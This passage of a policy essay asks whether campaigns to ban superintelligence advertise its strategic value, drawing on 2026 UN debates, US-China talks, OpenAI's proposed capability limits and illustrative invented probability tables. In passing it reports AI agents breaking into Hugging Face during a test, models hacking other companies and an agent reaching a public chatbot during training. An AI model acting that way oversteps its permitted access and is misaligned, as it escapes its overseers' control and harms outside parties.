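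Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He also described a molecular machine that his company had announced and that might prove useful in gene therapy, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. Governments could learn more about the value of AI from that session than from the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement. The briefers asked for measures short of a ban. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and quick reporting of incidents. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as one against using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify compliance. Bengio, who had signed the institute's statement, asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and agreements on making AI safe by design.

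Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any global scheme of control. He said that rapid progress was "not a reason to pause" and that the United States was "the leader in frontier superintelligence", according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He explained in the same speech that superintelligence was what people used to call AI, but a delegate who missed the explanation could have concluded that the United States already had the technology the institute wanted to prohibit.

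Britain took the other side. More than 70 of its parliamentarians have urged a ban, so its ministers had probably heard more of the campaign than any others except the Americans. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the council that technology companies could not be left to protect the public, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the session, wanted an international framework. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports both speeches. Both governments expressed interest in regulating AI, but neither endorsed a prohibition at the session.

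### China and the dialogue with Washington

At the session, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly "in their quest for digital hegemony". He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

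Fu was complaining about countries that want to keep AI for themselves, not about a ban on superintelligence. But Beijing could easily make the same complaint about an American ban, especially one with export controls. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would "keep it that way". If Beijing saw a ban as a way to keep that lead, any signal that superintelligence is strategically valuable would come more from the apparent benefit to America than from what campaigners said.

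Fu asked for access. He wanted open-source AI, cooperation and regulation. Open-source AI is difficult to reconcile with a ban, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The next day Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. These remarks suggest a government that wants a larger share of a technology it already knows about, but they are diplomatic statements, and a defence ministry's budget would be much better evidence.

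Before Trump and Xi met, their governments had been discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Axios reported on 25 September that they had agreed to such a channel and to a "super intelligence" dialogue. China's statement described the dialogue as one on AI, according to Reuters. Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’: Trump doubles down on renaming AI ‘superintelligence’* reports Trump's claim that Xi "loves" the new name for AI. Xi has said nothing about the name in public, and his interpreters kept using the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

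The two governments most able to race each other responded to the alarms of 2026 partly by arranging to warn each other about accidents, which the objector's chain of steps does not account for. But the dialogue is only a limited step. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. Four days after the announcement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

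### What else was pushing governments

Officials had many reasons to take more interest in AI in 2026, and they named most of them.

- Cyberattacks. The models had become good enough at hacking to prompt the June order.
- Rogue agents. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic later reported that its own models had hacked other companies. The Super Intelligence Force's review of how agencies learn about breaches is a fairly direct response to events like these.
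- China. Trump and Clayton brought up rival states constantly, and the US government had done so for years.
- Money. The leading laboratories had become very large businesses, and Anthropic had published a prospectus for selling its shares to the public. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* relays OpenAI's view that governments increasingly connect advanced AI with economic competitiveness as well as security. OpenAI has an interest in their thinking so.
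- The companies' own warnings. Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down. Trump called such fears a "hoax", so he had certainly noticed them.

The ban proposals were partly a response to the same events as the task force. Sanders's office cited the July escape of OpenAI's agents to argue for his bill, so the bill and the task force could have appeared within weeks of each other even if neither influenced the other.

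The long gap between the two rounds of ban proposals helps to separate the effect of the institute's statement from that of the attack on Hugging Face. If the statement had stirred up governments, they should have been most active in the months after October 2025, when it was fresh and the attack had not happened. In those months, the United States launched the Genesis Mission and issued the December order, both of which continued existing policy. The rush of activity came in September and October 2026, eleven months after the statement and two months after the attack.

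An objector could fairly reply that a petition is weak advertising, and that the test began only on 3 September 2026, when a senator proposed prison terms. Budgets are also slow, and programmes can be secret. A ministry persuaded in November 2025 might not have had money to spend until 2027, and it would not have told the Security Council. Espionage is also hard to interpret. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research and government contracts. Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, although he did not say that a state was behind it. If a foreign government did begin pursuing superintelligence after reading about a ban, its first steps might look more like this case than like an executive order.

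### Alarm that led to restraint

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, which had long said its goal was superintelligence, proposed limits on it. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published eight days earlier.

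The first part of the proposal is a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, which the industry could raise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one that did exactly what its makers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding. The second part is a series of capability thresholds. Before crossing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as its models have improved.

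To set a threshold, OpenAI would start from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use other evaluations alongside it. A model that gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight, on a geometric average, would have a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower, so the limit would be a minimum score for every developer's models. Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start when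 he made his proposal. Who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play are also undecided.

This proposal is much weaker than a ban. Limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people assumes that somebody will build it, and a doubtful official could learn from the proposal that a leading laboratory expects to get there and is afraid of what it is building. OpenAI has more to lose from that warning than a campaign group does, because it makes its money from more capable models. Altman wrote that the proposal was not "a natural position for me to be excited about", in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. That counts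 against the cynical view that it wants the limits because they would bind its rivals too. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and says it made the decision independently of any safety incident.

Supporters of a ban should be as careful with this evidence as objectors should be with the Genesis Mission. Altman and Brockman published their proposal thirteen months after the institute's statement and three months after the Act, so either could have influenced it. But OpenAI's stated reason was that its models were getting harder to monitor, and TechCrunch connects the September pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The companies might have done all of this even if nobody had proposed a ban.

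The alarm did not push everyone towards building faster. In Washington it encouraged both faster development and restraint, sometimes within the same document, as the June order shows. Voters may now add to the pressure for restraint. Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee devoted to AI policy. Trump still opposes broad limits, so the new Congress is likely to clash with him over them.

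## Choosing the wording, messenger and timing of a ban

Sanders has to reintroduce his bill in January 2027, and the British bill is at an early stage, so their drafters can still change the wording. They can also change who speaks for a ban and how publicly. Most of the choices that reduce the advertising effect have other drawbacks for the ban.

### The reason given

A drafter can justify a ban by arguing that nobody could control superintelligence, or that whoever has it will dominate everyone else. A security committee may find the second argument easier to grasp.

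The invented example shows how much the choice could matter. For the doubtful official, L is now 10, meaning she thinks losing control would be exactly as bad as victory would be good. Before any campaign, building superintelligence is worth 0.3 to her. She expects fewer experts to warn that nobody could control superintelligence if it were in fact controllable, so she puts the chance of hearing that warning at 0.3 under D (decisive), 0.7 under U (uncontrollable) and 0.1 under N (nothing special). A warning about domination fits a usable weapon better, so she puts the chance of hearing that one at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The last column gives the same calculation for the official who was already convinced.

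| Message | D after (from 0.20) | U after (from 0.10) | Worth of building, doubtful official | Worth of building, convinced official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| "No one can control it" | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.8 |
| No particular reason | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| "Whoever has it will dominate" | 0.52 | 0.17 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

The loss-of-control message turns both officials against building, and the power message makes both more eager to build. But even the loss-of-control message makes building more attractive to a doubtful official who sets L, the size of the loss, below about 5.4, because it still persuades her that superintelligence is not "nothing special". A drafter therefore has to explain how bad the loss would be as well as how likely it is, because an official who pictures a crashed computer network will not be deterred.

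She may also suspect that campaigners chose the warning to put her off, in which case she would expect to hear it whether or not it was true. If she puts the chance of hearing it at 0.5 under both D and U, the worth of building rises to about 2, and the careful wording has backfired. Nixon failed in this way when Moscow did not believe him. Evidence she can check, such as the reports on OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, should help more than better wording.

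These texts often include two further claims, that superintelligence is certainly possible and that the winner takes everything. In the model built by Roussel and colleagues, both make racing more attractive to states. If the loser of a safe race gets nothing, evenly matched states would join a mutual pause once the catastrophe was about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and each would pause alone at about 8.9 times. These thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning.

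A drafter gains by casting doubt on whether superintelligence would give a state a strategic advantage, and some scholars do doubt it. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence, and others who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. But a machine that can't beat countermeasures doesn't sound like one that could kill everybody, so this argument could weaken the case for a ban. It is safer to claim that no state would hold the advantage, because no state could control the machine.

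Threatening war to enforce a ban also advertises the value of superintelligence, because nobody threatens war over useless software. *If Anyone Builds It*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares propose such a threat, cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had carried on with its nuclear work through two decades of threats. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the treaty by Scher and colleagues handles the subject more carefully. It treats pre-emptive attack as something that frightened states might resort to without an agreement, and offers inspections and a way to settle disputes instead.

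### Texts that mix the reasons

Campaigners rarely give only one reason for a ban, because they write for several audiences at once. ControlAI's article *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which opposes both of those policies, illustrates the difficulty. In it, Leahy and Alfour call superintelligence uncontrollable and say any country would do well to ban it, even alone. But they also write that its "precursors", the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing it, "can be and often are strategic". Armies have used these precursors in Ukraine and in the conflict between the United States and Iran, and Leahy and Alfour describe Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding weaknesses in computer systems. They accuse American companies of giving such assets away to rivals.

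There is a good case for assuring a defence ministry that a ban would leave it the AI it already uses. The assurance makes the ban easier to accept, and the military value of today's AI is already well known. But a foreign official could take it as a reason to acquire everything needed to build superintelligence and stop just short of building it. Chips bought for permitted work could later train a forbidden system. Leahy and Alfour answer that states should regulate and monitor the precursors by international agreement, so their position is consistent. That position, however, depends on monitoring that doesn't exist, while the enthusiasm for precursors is already in print.

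Others make smaller concessions. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a British peer, grants that the major military powers have a "clear incentive" to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence, but argues that these powers could lose control of their own military systems, which no nation wants. A call for a treaty in the magazine Persuasion warns of AI able to overpower countries' "national security institutions", but that sentence doesn't make clear that the AI would be acting for nobody. Scher and colleagues write that an aligned superintelligence might give its makers "unrivalled" economic, military or technological power.

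That last passage would be hard to cut, because it answers people who fear that a ban would enable tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ban, perhaps one to ten individuals would control the most powerful technology in the world, and this reply depends on the claim about power. A drafter can put that claim in the same sentence as the warning about loss of control, so that it is harder to quote alone.

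Comparing a ban to nuclear non-proliferation treaties can suggest that superintelligence is worth having, because those treaties concern weapons that some states own and others want. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead proposes comparing it to a defensive military alliance of former rivals against an urgent threat to all of them. This presents superintelligence as an enemy rather than a possession, which fits the loss-of-control message. States left out may still wonder whether the alliance is really aimed at them.

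### Naming superintelligence or limiting its inputs

A law can ban superintelligence by name or limit something measurable that developers need, usually training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model).

If a ban names superintelligence, voters understand what they are supporting, and everything else stays legal. Many countries prohibit human cloning, which nobody is known to have done, so Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* is wrong as a matter of law when it objects that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." But inspectors would have no agreed test for superintelligence, and a company's lawyers would argue that its newest model didn't qualify. The name also makes the banned technology sound worth having. Because American officials now use the word for AI of every kind, the ban would also need to define it in the first lines, in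 terms that can be translated into Chinese.

A compute limit avoids most of this. A rule against training runs above 10²⁴ operations contains no claim about armies, and an inspector can check it by counting chips and hours. But the number of operations is only a proxy for ability, and any fixed limit soon becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and in a little over six it would fall below the 10²² at which their treaty starts monitoring. The requirement can also drop suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. According to Leahy and Alfour, training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, once cost around $43,000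 and now costs about $73.

A legislature that relies on a compute limit must therefore keep lowering it, and each cut brings more news about how close the danger has come. The Sanders bill lets an official adjust the limit, which should attract less attention than a vote.

Limiting research would slow the decline, but cheats could use a published list of forbidden methods to learn what to study. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by proposing that inspectors check that developers use only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, for example from a whitelist. A whitelist would reveal much less about which methods are considered dangerous.

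A drafter should also publish the reason for a limit along with the number. An official who sees a limit without an explanation could easily guess that it is meant to protect American companies. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* combines the approaches. It would prohibit superintelligence by name, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start Britain on negotiations for an international agreement. That structure seems right, with the control problem stated once, in plain terms, and dry numerical limits used for enforcement.

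### Who asks for it

Campaigners are the easiest messengers to find, but they are also the easiest to ignore. They can still write a bill for someone else to present, as they did in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the bill that Alex Sobel introduced, and that private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them. This is close to the worst arrangement for anyone worried that a ban would advertise superintelligence's strategic value, since it produces headlines with hardly any prospect of restraint. Its defenders would say that it gets the government's attention, which may be worth the risk where ministers already favour regulation.

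The most persuasive messenger would be a leading state that gave up its own lead, but none is available at present. Asked in September about slowing down, Trump replied that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams. Even if Congress passed a ban over his objections, foreign ministries would get the power message from the president and the control message from the statute. The treaty by Scher and colleagues has a related weakness. It makes the United States and China the initial members of the executive council that governs the agreement, because the agreement would not work without them. India resented the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for giving five states a higher rank, and it could resent this treaty too, although the United States and China would be giving up the same thing as everyone else.

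Weaker states could act together without waiting for Washington. Browne proposes in RUSI that Britain first prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition. Britain would give up more than a suspicious rival might assume, since Google DeepMind is based there, so the ban would have some of the force of a renunciation. The difficulty is recruiting other states, because an argument that will rouse an indifferent middle power is that somebody else's superintelligence could crush it, which is the power message. Forethought, a research organisation, openly recommends "waking middle powers up to superintelligence". It advises them to build factories, robots and semiconductors, and to keep a nuclear second strike if they have one, but not to develop frontier AI, because they would struggle to catch the United States. A government could easily be alarmed by the warning and still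 ignore the advice against developing frontier AI.

If campaigning for a ban tempts a state to pursue superintelligence, the harm is limited as long as catching up stays as hard as it is now. MIRI argues that a coalition could make a halt work without every country joining if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. On that view, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would strengthen a coalition more than their armies suggest, because they could withhold chips or chipmaking equipment from a state that the campaign had tempted.

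The laboratories know the technology best, but officials trust their motives less than any other messenger's. They also tend to say all at once that superintelligence is feasible, powerful and dangerous. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, did this in a single post in November. He announced that "Superintelligence is arriving" and, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports, said that it could speed up research in biology, weapons and economics, and that people might lose control of a system 1,000 times more capable than they are. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a ban, which is some evidence that listeners can notice the warning among the other claims. But a defence ministry may respond differently from a legislator who wants to rein in the companies.

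Laboratories would be more useful providing evidence than writing the ban. They can publish reports of incidents, let outsiders inspect them and commit to conditions. Hunt recalls that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. A drafter could try to turn several such remarks into signed commitments.

### Quiet talks or a public campaign

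In a private briefing, a campaigner can explain the control problem to an official and answer the official's doubts, which isn't possible in a headline. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and Miotti says it has shared a draft bill with offices in both parties. Private talks between governments could go further, since diplomats can discuss inspections without defending each concession publicly.

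Quiet talks build no public support, however, and a president can drop a private understanding at no cost. The other danger is discovery. Suppose the doubtful official finds out that two great powers have been holding secret talks on superintelligence, and knows nothing of what they said. Governments seldom hold secret talks about nothing, so she might put the chance of this at 0.5 under D, 0.5 under U and only 0.05 under N. Building would then be worth about 2.5 to her, up from 0.3. That is much worse than the result of an open campaign about losing control. (These numbers are invented too, but the reason behind them is sound enough: secrecy removes the explanation and leaves the importance.)

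Diplomats can reduce that risk by disclosing that talks are taking place while keeping their contents private. They could use the dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, since its existence is already public. They should also have a statement about loss of control ready to publish on the day of a leak.

### When to go public

A campaign for a ban publicizes the strategic value of superintelligence before it restrains anyone, so a drafter wants the gap between publicity and restraint to be short. Scher and colleagues would build up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. This brings some restraint early but requires several announcements. Leahy and Alfour prefer agreements that take effect only once enough states have joined. No country then has to trust the others first, but the gap lasts until the last necessary state signs,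 and a leading state that signs on those terms gives up nothing until then. One remedy is for the leading state to stop its largest training runs while the others decide.

A ban with a known starting date also encourages a rush to train models before that date. The drafter can reduce this incentive by applying the ban to any model whose training was unfinished when the bill was introduced.

Waiting also carries a risk. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist today, but expect that this may change as governments recognise what superintelligence could mean for their power. If they are right, governments will learn of its strategic value anyway, and campaigners who speak early can at least pair that message with a warning about losing control. The best time is probably soon after a public failure of control, when the warning is easy to believe and the subject is already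 in the news.

### Signs that the effect is occurring

The delays in this table are estimates from the ordinary pace of politics, hiring, publishing and budgets.

| Sign | How soon it would show | What else could explain it | What a drafter could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials cite the ban as a reason to want superintelligence | Days to months in speeches; decades in archives | They are selling a project they already had | Rewrite the passage they quote, and answer them directly |
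| A state recruits AI researchers for unnamed work | One to six months | Better pay, visas, ordinary competition | Fund posts in safety research and protect whistleblowers |
| Researchers suddenly stop publishing | Six months to a year | Commercial secrecy, or obedience to the ban | Offer mutual inspections |
| New budget lines | Six to eighteen months | Permitted military AI, or replacing lost imports | Offer shared access to permitted AI, and press the control argument on the finance ministry |
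| Large chip orders and unexplained data centres | One to three years | Commercial demand | Tighten chip tracking and export controls |

Citation of the ban is the earliest sign, and the only one that points to the ban without a baseline for comparison. Someone should record a baseline for the other signs before the next bill appears. Rendall and colleagues supply part of it. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, so a sudden turn to secrecy would stand out. Recruitment should be visible too, because Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. But Leahy and Alfour note that researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have already gone back to China to join or found companies, so a few more departures would prove nothing. If a dozen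 researchers left for the same state institute within a few months, after a minister had quoted the bill, that would be stronger evidence of a response to the ban.

The drafter would do better to test the wording before publishing the bill, because afterwards she can only change later texts. She could show two versions to retired defence officials from several countries, ask them what the sponsors seem to believe and how their former ministries would respond, and drop the version that makes them want a superintelligence programme.
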